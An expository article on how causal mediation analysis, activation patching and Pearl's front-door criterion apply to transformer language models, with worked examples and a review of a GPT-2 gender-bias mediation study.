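# Causal mediation analysis and the front-door criterion inside transformers: what their assumptions license

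## Transformers as causal models

Causal mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods for estimating how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. It developed in epidemiology and the social sciences, where the cause might be a drug, the mediator blood pressure, and the outcome a stroke. Since about 2020, researchers have applied the same theory to the insides of language models. They pick a part of the network as the mediator, replace the numbers it produces, and measure how the model's output changes. The front-door criterion, a related result by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, uses a mediator to recover a causal effect when something unobserved influences both cause and outcome.

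Statisticians developed the assumptions behind causal mediation analysis and the front-door criterion with people in mind. Inside a neural network, some of these assumptions hold automatically, some fail, and others no longer matter because anyone with the network's weights can rerun it and change its computation partway through. Telling them apart requires knowing what a language model computes and how causal inference defines a cause.

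### One forward pass

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next, in a computation called a forward pass. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the forward pass in a form that suits causal analysis. The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. In each layer, attention heads first move information between positions, for instance from "Colosseum" to the "in" two words later, and add their outputs to the stream. Then an MLP block, a small network that works on each position separately, adds its output. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score,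 or logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

```
r[0] = embeddings of the prompt's tokens
s[l] = r[l-1] + sum of the head outputs computed from r[l-1]
r[l] = s[l]   + MLP output computed from s[l]
p    = softmax(final matrix applied to r[L])
```

Here r is the residual stream, s is the stream midway through a layer, and l counts the layers up to L, which is 96 for GPT-3. The lines omit a rescaling step (layer normalization) and the encoding of word order, but otherwise describe the whole model.

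Each head is a smaller set of equations. At position i it computes weights A_ij over the current and earlier positions j, and it outputs W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V r_j, a weighted average of the residual stream vectors r_j passed through two learned matrices. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are added, so an experimenter can replace one head's contribution without changing those of the other heads in that layer.

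*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a mechanism, a function that determines its value from the values of the others. A forward pass has this form, so *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) treats it as a deterministic structural causal model, with activations as the variables and layer computations as the equations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, such a model predicts the effects of interventions and determines the truth, or at least the probability, of counterfactual claims.

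An intervention overrides an equation. Geiger and colleagues define the basic kind as replacing one variable's mechanism with a constant while leaving every other mechanism unchanged. Pearl writes this with the do-operator, where do(M := m) sets the variable M to the value m regardless of its usual causes. In a transformer, this takes a few lines of code. The software runs the model up to the chosen component, replaces the vector that component produced, and continues the run. The arithmetic doesn't restrict the choice of replacement. Downstream values are computed using the new vector, while upstream values stay the same.

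The researcher chooses what counts as one variable. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the network's computation graph as the full causal graph from input to output, then lists several ways to divide it, including by neurons, heads, whole layers, or directions in activation space. The code does not always give a reason to prefer one division. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the coordinates of the residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, would not change the model's behavior. There is therefore no more reason to treat a single coordinate of the stream as a variable than any other direction in it.

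### Potential outcomes and confounders

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use the example of a job-training program. A is 1 for a person who enrolls and 0 for one who does not, and Y is whether the person finds work. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the program and Y(0) without it, and the program's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference, so most studies estimate the average effect over a population instead.

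Simply comparing people who enrolled with people who did not gives a wrong estimate of the program's average effect if motivation drives both enrollment and success. In an invented example, 80 of 100 motivated job-seekers enroll, but only 20 of 100 unmotivated ones do. Among the motivated, 70% find work with the program and 60% without it. Among the unmotivated, 40% find work with it and 30% without it. The program adds ten points in each group, yet 64 of the 100 participants find work, compared with 36 of the 100 non-participants, a gap of 28 points.

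Motivation is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two variables vary together beyond any effect of one on the other. In a causal graph, where arrows run from causes to effects, it creates the path enrollment ← motivation → work, called a back-door path because it begins with an arrow into the supposed cause. A lottery for places would delete that arrow, and so does the intervention do(A := 1). The 64% describes only the people who chose to sign up. If everyone had to enroll, 55% would find work, and if nobody could, 45% would.

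Without a lottery, a researcher who recorded motivation can compare like with like and average over the groups:

P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σ_l P(Y | A = a, L = l) P(L = l)

where L stands for motivation. This blocks the back-door path and returns the correct 55 and 45. It depends on there being no further confounder, which the data cannot confirm. A researcher who did not record motivation is stuck, because the same 64 and 36 would appear if the program did nothing whatever and about 73% of the motivated and 27% of the unmotivated found work regardless. Identification means ruling that out: showing that the available data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for the estimand, the exact quantity that the study sets out to measure.

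### What a network offers that a job-seeker does not

Most of these difficulties disappear inside a transformer. Researchers can save any activation, and the code and weights are the equations. Geiger and colleagues contrast this with weather, brains and economies, whose smallest variables nobody can measure and set "with perfect precision and accuracy". Most importantly, a researcher can run the same prompt twice. If Y is the probability of "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in", the researcher can compute it in an ordinary run and again with one head overwritten. This gives both potential outcomes for the same unit, so there is no need to randomize or to average over a population.

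A transformer can be treated as a causal model because each forward pass is deterministic. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write each layer's activations as a function of the previous layer's, starting from the input. With fixed weights, the prompt therefore determines every hidden activation, apart from rounding differences between runs. Randomness enters when the software samples a token from the output probabilities. The software adds that token to the input for the next pass, so generating a long reply alternates between deterministic computations and random draws.

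Confounding can still mislead someone who only observes the network. Suppose a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, predicts from one layer whether the model will refuse a request. Joshi and colleagues note that earlier layers may encode some other concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. For a single head, the back-door path is head ← residual stream → later layers → output, since the stream that feeds the head also runs past it. This path alone could produce a correlation between the head's output and refusal over a thousand prompts. Overwriting the head's output cuts the arrow into it, so any change in the reply comes from the new value.

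Joshi and colleagues are warier about counterfactual claims, which concern what would have happened in one particular case. They hold that claims about what a model would have output on the same prompt, under an intervention that nobody performed, remain largely unverifiable. Wang and colleagues use a coin toss to show why counterfactual questions are harder than questions about interventions in general. Suppose someone offers you $10,000 for calling a toss correctly, and you call heads and lose. Heads is no worse a call than tails on average, but tails would have won you the money on that toss, which you can know only if you know how the coin fell.

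This seems too strict for activations, because a forward pass has no unobserved randomness. One of their own examples is the question of which change in activations would have made a model refuse a particular jailbreak prompt. Anyone with the weights can check a proposed change by rerunning the prompt with it in place. The caution does apply to claims about concepts. The question "Would the model have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful?" doesn't specify a vector, so there is no change to test yet.

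### Three causal graphs

All of this applies to the graph inside a forward pass, which runs from the prompt through the activations to the output probabilities. The weights are constant in this graph, so they cannot confound anything. In a comparison across several models, the weights vary and can confound. Questions about components, such as which heads carry the landmark's identity to the end of the sentence, are about the graph inside a forward pass.

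Prompts have causes and replies have effects, so there is a second causal graph, which covers the world around the model. Geiger and colleagues illustrate its upstream half with CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews. The food, service, noise and ambiance of a real meal shape a written review, and a network takes the review as input and outputs a star rating. Rerunning the network on the same review cannot show how much the quality of the food affects the rating, because the diner ate one meal and wrote one review of it. Restaurants with good food may also have good service, which is the same problem as in the job-training example. This problem also arises downstream of the model. Whether a chatbot's advice improves people's health depends on who asks, what they ask and what they do with the reply, and controlling attention heads does not give an experimenter control over any of these.

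Training has its own causal graph, in which data affect weights and weights affect behavior. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) draws one for prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", with properties of the training data among the causes of the model's answer. *Preserving Commonsense Knowledge from Pre-trained Language Models via Causal Inference* (2023) uses the intervention do(P = 0), where P is the pretraining data, and so defines the effect of pretraining as the difference between a model fine-tuned from pretrained weights and one fine-tuned from random weights. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), the treatment is training on one particular text, and the outcome is how well the model predicts that text afterwards. The fundamental problem of causal inference applies here, because the developer trained the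 model once, with the data in one order, and there is no matching model that never saw the text. A second training run could produce one, but it costs so much that most such questions have to be answered by statistical estimation.

Asiaee's experiments involve two of these graphs. They keep the prompt the same and copy activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model, so they compare two sets of weights but intervene within a single pass. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, copying the activations of five components recovered more than 90% of the increase in the reference answers' likelihood from fine-tuning, on both a general-knowledge test and a biomedical one. This locates the gain inside the network, but identifying the training examples that produced it would require analyzing the training graph.

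### Activation patching

An intervention needs a value to put in. Zero is one option, and researchers call that zero ablation. Activation patching takes the value from the model itself, run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a clean prompt a, "The Colosseum is in", and a contrast prompt a', "The Louvre is in". For a component M the procedure is:

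1. Run the model on a' and save the component's activation, M(a').
2. Run the model on a, and when the computation reaches the component, overwrite M(a) with M(a').
3. Let the rest of the pass recompute, and read off the output, for instance the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

The result is Y(a, M(a')), the output on the clean prompt with one component set to the state it would have had on the contrast prompt. Inserting a contrast activation into the clean run is called noising. In denoising, the model instead runs on the Louvre prompt with the Colosseum activation inserted, which gives Y(a', M(a)). Researchers usually test every layer or head in turn. The same operation is also called interchange intervention, resample ablation or causal tracing, although some authors reserve the last term for a variant that corrupts the prompt with random noise.

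The contrast prompt determines which components patching can find. Using the Louvre as the contrast picks out components that process the landmark, while using an Italian version of the same sentence picks out components that register the language. A component that only registers that the answer should be a place behaves the same on both English prompts, so patching between them will miss it however much the model depends on it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, says that the contrast prompt essentially defines the task. It uses two kinds of contrast prompt, one that changes the symbol of the correct option and one that changes its content. The estimand of a patching experiment therefore includes the pair of prompts and the output measure as well as the component.

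Many studies rescale denoising results so that 0 means the contrast run's behavior and 1 means the clean run's, but scores can fall outside that range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats such scores as a sign that the component interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the network. They may be, but they would also arise in a purely additive network if another component pushed the opposite way.

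Noising and denoising can also give different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that produces the right answer only if A and B both carry clean values. Noising A breaks the behavior, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B still has its contrast value. If C needs only one of A and B to be clean, denoising A restores the behavior, and noising A has no effect because B is still clean. In their terms, noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behavior, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Mediation analysis defines its natural direct and indirect effects using the outcomes of these same two interventions, Y(a, M(a')) and Y(a', M(a)).

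## Direct and indirect effects, and how patching computes them

Y(a, M(a')) is the outcome under treatment a when the mediator has the value it would have had under treatment a'. Statisticians call it a nested counterfactual because it contains another counterfactual, M(a'). Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) uses the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. If a means taking the drug, a' means not taking it, and M is aspirin intake, then Y(a, M(a')) is a patient's outcome on the drug with as much aspirin as that patient would have taken without the drug.

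The total effect (TE) is Y(a) − Y(a'). This equals Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a', M(a')), because setting a mediator to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. Holding everybody's aspirin intake at the same dose m removes aspirin from the comparison and gives the controlled direct effect, Y(a, m) − Y(a', m), which can vary with m. There is no controlled indirect effect, because no choice of m shuts off the drug's direct route to the disease. For this reason, Pearl considered indirect effects void of operational meaning in his 2000 book. Nested counterfactuals avoid this problem by holding the treatment fixed and changing only the mediator, from M(a') to M(a).

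The treatment can stay at a or at a' while the mediator changes, so there are two ways to split the total effect:

TE = [Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a'))] + [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a'))]

TE = [Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a', M(a'))] + [Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a', M(a))]

In each line the first bracket is an indirect effect and the second is a direct effect. The epidemiologists Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, worked on this separation nine years before Pearl and called the four brackets "pure" and "total" effects. Pearl called the two pure effects "natural". Later papers, including *Semiparametric Theory for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser, 2012) and *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018), use "natural indirect effect" for the total indirect effect instead. The advantage is that this effect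 and the natural direct effect always add up to the total effect.

| Difference | Name from 1992 | Name from 2001 | Name used below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) | total indirect effect | none of its own | natural indirect effect (NIE), from noising |
| Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a', M(a')) | pure indirect effect | natural indirect effect | pure indirect effect (PIE), from denoising |
| Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a')) | pure direct effect | natural direct effect | pure direct effect |
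| Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a', M(a)) | total direct effect | none of its own | total direct effect |

The choice of names can change a conclusion. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. The drug cures this patient, so the total effect is 1. The pure direct effect is 0 because the drug fails without the extra aspirin, and the pure indirect effect is 0 because the extra aspirin fails without the drug. Pearl calls these the natural direct and indirect effects, so in his vocabulary both natural effects are 0 even though the drug cures the patient. The NIE in the table's last column, however, is 1. Pearl's general theorem says that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from a to a'. In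 linear models, the total effect is the sum of his two effects.

In *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms*, a lecture for economists, Chetty and Imai (2025) avoid the clash by writing NIE(1) and NIE(0), where the number is the treatment value held fixed. Papers on language models mostly use just "indirect effect", so readers have to work out which one it is from the formula.

### Estimating the effects in people

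Data on people never contain Y(a, M(a')). *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) describes the experiment that would reveal it. A researcher would assign someone to a' and record the mediator, then assign the same person to a while holding the mediator at the recorded value. This is usually impossible because people generally can't return to their original state after the first treatment. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomized crossover trial, which gives people both treatments in turn but does not set the mediator, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

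Researchers therefore estimate the average of Y(a, M(a')) from ordinary data, which requires assumptions. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser give a standard list. Let A be the treatment a person actually received, X the characteristics recorded beforehand, and ⊥ statistical independence. The assumptions must hold for every choice of a and a' from the two treatments, including when they are equal.

- Consistency: anyone who received a has the mediator value M(a), and anyone who received a and had mediator value m has the outcome Y(a, m).
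- Overlap, or positivity: P(A = a | X) > 0 and P(M = m | A = a, X) > 0. Among people with the same X, both treatments occur, and every mediator value occurs under each.
- No confounding of the treatment: {Y(a', m), M(a)} ⊥ A | X.
- No confounding of the mediator: Y(a', m) ⊥ M | A = a, X.

The last two together make up sequential ignorability. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) proved that a version of it identifies the average indirect effect, and warned that it may be too strong in many applied settings. The paper also proposed a sensitivity analysis, which checks how well a finding would survive an unmeasured confounder.

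Randomizing the treatment guarantees the third condition, but no experiment guarantees the fourth. Among people who received a, the observed mediator is M(a), so the fourth condition requires M(a) to be independent of Y(a', m). When a and a' differ, these quantities belong to different worlds, and no person can be observed in both, which is why statisticians call this cross-world independence. Randomizing the mediator as well doesn't help, because it hides the value each person's mediator would otherwise have taken.

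With all four conditions, and leaving out X for brevity, the average follows in three steps:

```
E[Y(a, M(a'))] = Σ_m E[Y(a, m) | M(a') = m] P(M(a') = m)
               = Σ_m E[Y(a, m)] P(M(a') = m)
               = Σ_m E[Y | A = a, M = m] P(M = m | A = a')
```

The first line follows from elementary probability. The second uses cross-world independence to drop the condition M(a') = m. The third, Pearl's mediation formula, uses the other assumptions to replace counterfactual quantities with observable ones. The formula weights the outcomes of people under one treatment by how common each mediator value is under the other.

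Suppose a lottery decides who gets a place on a job-training program, and the mediator is a certificate that people can also earn elsewhere. In this invented example, 80% of participants and 20% of non-participants earn the certificate. Among participants, 70% of those with the certificate and 50% of those without it find work. Among non-participants, the figures are 50% and 40%. Overall, 66% of participants and 42% of non-participants find work, so the total effect is 24 points. If participants held certificates only as often as non-participants do, the formula gives 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54% finding work. The NIE is therefore 66 − 54 = 12 points, and the pure direct effect is 54 − 42 = 12 points. The PIE is only 6 points, because the certificate raises employment by 10 points among non-participants, compared with 20 among participants.

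The NIE estimate depends heavily on the cross-world assumption. Robins and colleagues give bounds for the case where every other condition holds but that one may fail. For these figures, the bounds put the 54% anywhere between 30% and 70%, and so the NIE anywhere between −4 and 36 points. More data of the same kind would not narrow the range.

They also show how the assumption can fail without anyone being able to tell. Their example compares people inside and outside a trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. Inside the trial, researchers assign the drug at random, and a clinic treats its side effects on the eye. Outside it, people decide whether to buy the drug, and there is no clinic. People who are keener on medicine buy the drug when outside the trial and use the clinic when inside it.

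In an example with invented numbers, half of the population is keen. Outside the trial, the keen half buys the drug and the other half doesn't. Inside the trial, 30% of people without the drug lose vision. With the drug, none of the keen do, and 20% of the others do. The mediation formula averages the 10% rate of vision loss among drug-takers and the 30% rate among the rest, and predicts that 20% would lose vision if people had the clinic but chose the drug as they do outside the trial. The true figure is 15%, because the people who would choose the drug are the same people whom the clinic protects. An experiment that randomized both trial membership and the drug would show no sign of confounding, because inside the trial a random draw decides who gets the drug, and outside it keenness can affect vision only through the drug.

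### The same conditions in a forward pass

Here the treatment is a whole prompt, either the Colosseum prompt (a) or the Louvre prompt (a'), and the mediator is the output of one attention head.

Consistency depends on correct code. Researchers can easily test patching software by saving M(a) and writing it back into a run on a, which should give the same output as the ordinary run. Interference between units, which worries epidemiologists because, for example, one person's vaccination can protect another, doesn't arise between separate forward passes.

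The independence conditions hold trivially because, with fixed weights, M(a) and M(a') are constant vectors. A constant is independent of everything, so nothing can confound it, and cross-world independence holds too.

Overlap fails completely when M(a) and M(a') differ, because the clean prompt a produces M(a) with probability 1 and M(a') with probability 0. The mediation formula requires the average outcome when the prompt is a and the activation is M(a'), but that combination never occurs. However many times we record the model on these two prompts, we observe only the outcomes Y(a) and Y(a').

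Anyone with the weights can still compute the effect by running Y(a, M(a')). Patching is the two-step experiment that Robins and colleagues described as usually impossible. Chetty and Imai discuss the human version, which also requires assuming that the first treatment doesn't carry over into the second period, since a drug may change the patient. A second forward pass starts from the same weights and is unaffected by the first, unless the software reuses stored activations by mistake.

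Patching also lets researchers compute natural effects that they could not identify from data alone. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser cite a proof that, without further assumptions, data cannot identify natural effects if the treatment changes a variable that influences both mediator and outcome, even when researchers have measured that variable. This is the normal situation inside a transformer, because the prompt changes the residual stream that feeds the chosen head and also runs past it. Effects along a single path are even harder to identify. Pearl gives an example with two mediators, Z and W, where the data do not determine the effect along the path treatment → Z → W → outcome, even without unobserved confounders. In a transformer, a researcher can compute this effect by feeding each component the version of its inputs that the path requires.

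In human studies, the closest thing to patching is a treatment whose ingredients can be separated. Robins and colleagues use the example of nicotine-free cigarettes. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins in smoke have no effect on blood pressure. Someone who switches to nicotine-free cigarettes then has a smoker's exposure to the other toxins and a non-smoker's blood pressure. Their outcome is Y(a, M(a')), which a trial could measure. This works only if nicotine and the other toxins act along separate routes. In a network, the experimenter sets the routes, so that one component receives its input from the Louvre prompt while the rest of the model runs on the Colosseum prompt. The resulting mixture may not resemble anything the network computes on ordinary text.

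Most studies average over many prompt pairs, and M(a') varies from pair to pair. An unusual sentence may produce both an unusual activation and an unusual response to patching, so cross-world independence no longer holds automatically. Researchers don't need it if they patch within each pair and average the results, because every term comes from an actual run. Patching in an activation from a randomly chosen contrast prompt changes the estimand. Chetty and Imai call its counterpart in people an interventional indirect effect, in which the mediator's value is drawn independently from its distribution under the other treatment. Interventional direct and indirect effects add up to a total that need not equal the ordinary total effect. A study that pairs its prompts at random may therefore disagree with one that matches them, even if both have correct code.

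### A toy model

A very small model is enough to separate the effects. Let M be the chosen component, let B stand for the bypass (everything that reaches the output without going through M), and let

Y = M + B + MB

with M and B both equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. There are four possible runs:

| Run | M | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, Y(a) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Noising, Y(a, M(a')) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
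| Denoising, Y(a', M(a)) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contrast, Y(a') | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total effect is 3. Noising lowers the output from 3 to 1, so the NIE is 2. Denoising raises it from 0 to 1, so the PIE is 1. The two differ because the product term MB contributes only when both parts carry clean values, so noising removes it but denoising doesn't restore it. The interaction effect, INT = NIE − PIE, is therefore 1.

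One researcher could correctly report that M carries two thirds of the effect, and another that it carries one third. The direct effects are ambiguous in the same way, since the pure direct effect is 1 and the total direct effect is 2. Each split from the start of this section adds up to 3, as 2 + 1 or 1 + 2. Adding the two pure effects gives 2 because it omits the interaction, and adding the two total effects gives 4 because it counts the interaction twice.

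### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues were the first to apply this theory to transformers, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They mainly studied GPT-2, in five sizes from 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters, and asked which parts of it carry gender stereotypes from the prompt to the prediction.

For the prompt "The nurse said that", the outcome is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". In general, it is the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation divided by that of the stereotypical one. The treatment replaces "nurse" with "man". In their worked example, the ratio is 3.1% / 22.4%, about 0.14, for "nurse" and 31.5% / 2.4%, about 13.1, for "man". They define every effect as a proportional change from the unedited prompt, so the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

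To measure the indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the prompt and set the mediator to its value for "man". With "man" as a and "nurse" as a', this is a PIE divided by the baseline ratio. To measure the direct effect, they use "man" in the prompt and set the mediator to its value for "nurse", which gives a pure direct effect on the same scale.

They ran two sets of experiments. The first used single neurons at the position of the profession word as mediators, with 2,873 prompts built from 17 templates and 169 professions. The second used attention heads as mediators, with sentences from two existing datasets, Winobias (160 development and 130 test examples) and Winogender (44 examples). A typical prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer. In this second set, the treatment changes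 "she" to "he". They replaced the weights that determine where a head attends, but not the vectors it collects from those positions, so any effect the changed pronoun has through those vectors counts as part of the direct effect.

| Model | Parameters | Heads | Winobias TE | Winogender TE | Professions TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| distil | 82M | 72 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| small | 117M | 144 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
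| medium | 345M | 384 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| large | 774M | 720 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| xl | 1,558M | 1,200 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |
| small, random weights | 117M | 144 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The last row shows that the effects come from training. They mostly grow with model size on Winobias and Winogender, but don't follow it closely on the professions. Vig and colleagues calculated the Winobias and Winogender figures after dropping every sentence with a negative total effect and the bottom quarter of those with a positive one, which left 87 of the 160 Winobias sentences for GPT-2 small. Without the filter, the effect falls from 0.25 to 0.12 for that model and from 1.05 to 0.66 for the xl model. The trend with size remains, but the filtered averages describe only sentences chosen for showing the effect.

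A few of the models' components accounted for much of the effect. In GPT-2 small, 10 of the 144 heads together matched the indirect effect of patching all of them, and the first six that a greedy search picked were in layers 4 and 5. One of these heads attended to the stereotypical candidate ("nurse" for "she"), another to the words just after it, and a third, in layer 4, to the other candidate. About 4% of neurons together matched the full effect, and more than half of those were in the embedding layer and the first layer after it. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the indirect effect, so ten can match the whole in part because the effects of the rest partly cancel out.

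Vig and colleagues patched components one at a time, added up the effects, and compared the sum with the effect of patching the same components together. For heads, the two figures differed by 0.7% to 11.3%. The difference was much larger for neurons. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0, while patching every neuron at once had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons combine synergistically.

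The outcome measure could produce much of that gap. Suppose ten neurons each multiply the ratio of "he" to "she" by 1.6, with no interaction in the logits. Each neuron alone has an effect of 0.6, so the ten effects sum to 6, but together the neurons multiply the ratio by about 110, for an effect of about 109. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two logits, and on that scale the ten contributions add. "Synergy" in a ratio is therefore compatible with neurons that act independently. But Vig and colleagues repeated many of their analyses with three other measures and found similar patterns, though one of the three is also based on ratios.

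They were surprised to find that direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect, both for the top heads individually and for all heads together. As the toy model shows, two pure effects need not do this. They proved that the sum is exact if Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) equals Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') for every sentence, that is, if noising and denoising agree and INT is zero. They then checked this equality for every head on every Winobias sentence. A line fitted to one side against the other had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78, so noising and denoising agreed closely on average, with a fair amount of scatter in individual cases.

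This is good evidence about those heads on those sentences, but it won't necessarily hold elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, the Winobias treatment changes the ratio by about 25%, and almost any smooth function is close to linear over a small enough change. The profession prompts change it more than a hundredfold, which would have been a much harder test, but patching all the neurons there amounts to replacing the word itself, so the indirect effect equals the total effect by definition and the direct effect is zero.

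The findings partly held in other models. Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also predict text from left to right, showed the same concentration in a few heads and the same near-additivity. Results were mixed for BERT and its relatives, which fill in blanks. In the large BERT model, the effect looked concentrated or spread out depending on the method used to score continuations of several words.

Vig and colleagues note that the causal literature is often about identifying effects from observed data. They can skip this step because they can run the same sentence through a trained model under any intervention and observe the outcome. The only assumption they needed was no interaction, and they needed it only for the direct and indirect effects to sum to the total effect.

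In the reviews that NeurIPS published in 2020, a reviewer of the shorter conference version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, complained that the paper did not specify the assumptions of mediation analysis, such as consistency and no unmeasured confounding. The reviewer suggested that residual connections might violate the no-confounding assumption, and asked what the intervention would be for a neuron that encodes one topic out of twenty. After reading the reply, the reviewer recommended acceptance.

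The worry about residual connections applies to effects inferred from recorded activations, but not to these, which the experimenters computed by overwriting components. The question about twenty topics is harder to dismiss, because each of the 190 pairs of topics defines its own contrast and there is no single effect of "topic". The gender study has a mild version of the same problem, because "man" differs from "nurse" in occupation as well as gender.

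### When the graph has no hidden layers

*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) seems at first to contradict all this, because it claims that the input features of an ordinary neural network have only direct effects on its output. Its example is a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. In the world, status influences education, and both influence the job a person gets, but in the network the three are separate input neurons with no connections between them, so changing status doesn't change education.

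The disagreement is about which variables belong in the graph. Reddy and colleagues marginalize the hidden layers by substituting the hidden equations into one another until the output is a function of the inputs alone. In the toy model, this removes M and B and leaves a single arrow from prompt to output, so the whole effect of 3 is direct. The computation is unchanged, but an indirect effect is defined relative to a chosen mediator, and this graph has no mediators. Reddy and colleagues cite the study by Vig's team as the closest earlier work and describe it as an analysis of already trained models with a different objective.

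Their own remedy is to add the missing arrows to the network as connections among the input neurons, following a known causal graph, for instance from status to education. They train the network in two alternating phases. In the first, the new connections stay frozen while the rest of the network learns from the true features. In the second, the network predicts each downstream feature from its causes and uses the prediction as input, and training penalizes differences between the predicted and true values. They can then use Pearl's formula to compute an indirect effect of status through education and job role, holding status at its baseline value and giving education and job role the values they would have had if status had changed.

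Unlike patching hidden layers, this answers a question about people. But the added connections learn how education depends on status from records of real people, so Reddy and colleagues have to assume that no unobserved confounder influences the variables in their graph. Vig and colleagues did not need this assumption.

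## The front-door criterion and the problem it solves

Pearl devised the front-door criterion for cases where researchers can neither randomize the treatment nor adjust for the confounder. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) illustrates it with smoking and lung cancer. The tobacco industry had argued that a gene might cause both cancer and a craving for nicotine. Researchers had not measured such a gene and could not randomly assign people to smoke, so they could not tell from the correlation alone how many of the extra cancers among smokers, if any, were caused by smoking.

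Pearl's way out is to measure something that lies between cause and effect, in this case the tar in people's lungs:

```
smoking → tar → cancer
smoking ← genotype → cancer
```

If smoking causes cancer only through tar, and the gene influences tar only through smoking, then we can calculate the effect of smoking on cancer from records of smoking, tar and cancer, without observing the gene.

Economists usually handle an unobserved confounder with an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts the treatment from outside, such as the price of cigarettes in a study of smoking. *Mediating Instrumental Variables* (Pearl, 1993) presented an early version of the front-door idea as a complement to that method. Because the two methods rest on very different assumptions, agreement between them would be strong evidence for the estimated effect. Without assumptions about the form of the equations, an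 instrument generally gives only bounds on the effect, while a suitable mediator gives its exact value.

### Three conditions and overlap

Write X for the treatment, as Pearl does, M for the mediator, Y for the outcome and U for the unobserved common cause. The criterion has three conditions:

1. M intercepts every directed path from X to Y. In other words, the treatment has no effect that bypasses the mediator.
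2. There is no open back-door path from X to M.
3. X blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

A path is open if it can produce a correlation. The path smoking ← genotype → cancer ← tar begins with an arrow into smoking, but it is closed because two arrows meet at cancer, and sharing an effect doesn't by itself make two things correlated. The path tar ← smoking ← genotype → cancer is open. Comparing people with the same smoking status closes it, so the third condition holds.

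The textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* adds an overlap requirement, P(x, m) > 0 for every combination of treatment and mediator. If smoking is the treatment and tar in the lungs is the mediator, some smokers must have no tar and some non-smokers must have it, perhaps from polluted air. If the treatment fully determines the mediator, as a prompt determines a hidden activation, some combinations never occur.

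### The formula in two steps

The first step is the effect of smoking on tar. No open back-door path connects them, so a plain comparison of smokers with non-smokers is correct:

P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x)

The second step is the effect of tar on cancer. The gene confounds this relationship, but only along the path that runs through smoking, and the study recorded smoking. The adjustment formula from the job-training example therefore applies, with smoking in the place of motivation:

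P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x' P(y | m, x') P(x')

Here x' runs over both smoking and not smoking. Because smoking affects cancer only through tar, the two results can be chained together. Setting smoking to x produces each level of tar with probability P(m | x), and each level of tar then has the effect just calculated:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x' P(y | m, x') P(x')

This is the front-door formula. In a linear model, it reduces to the product of two regression coefficients, one for the effect of X on M and one for the effect of M on Y with X held fixed.

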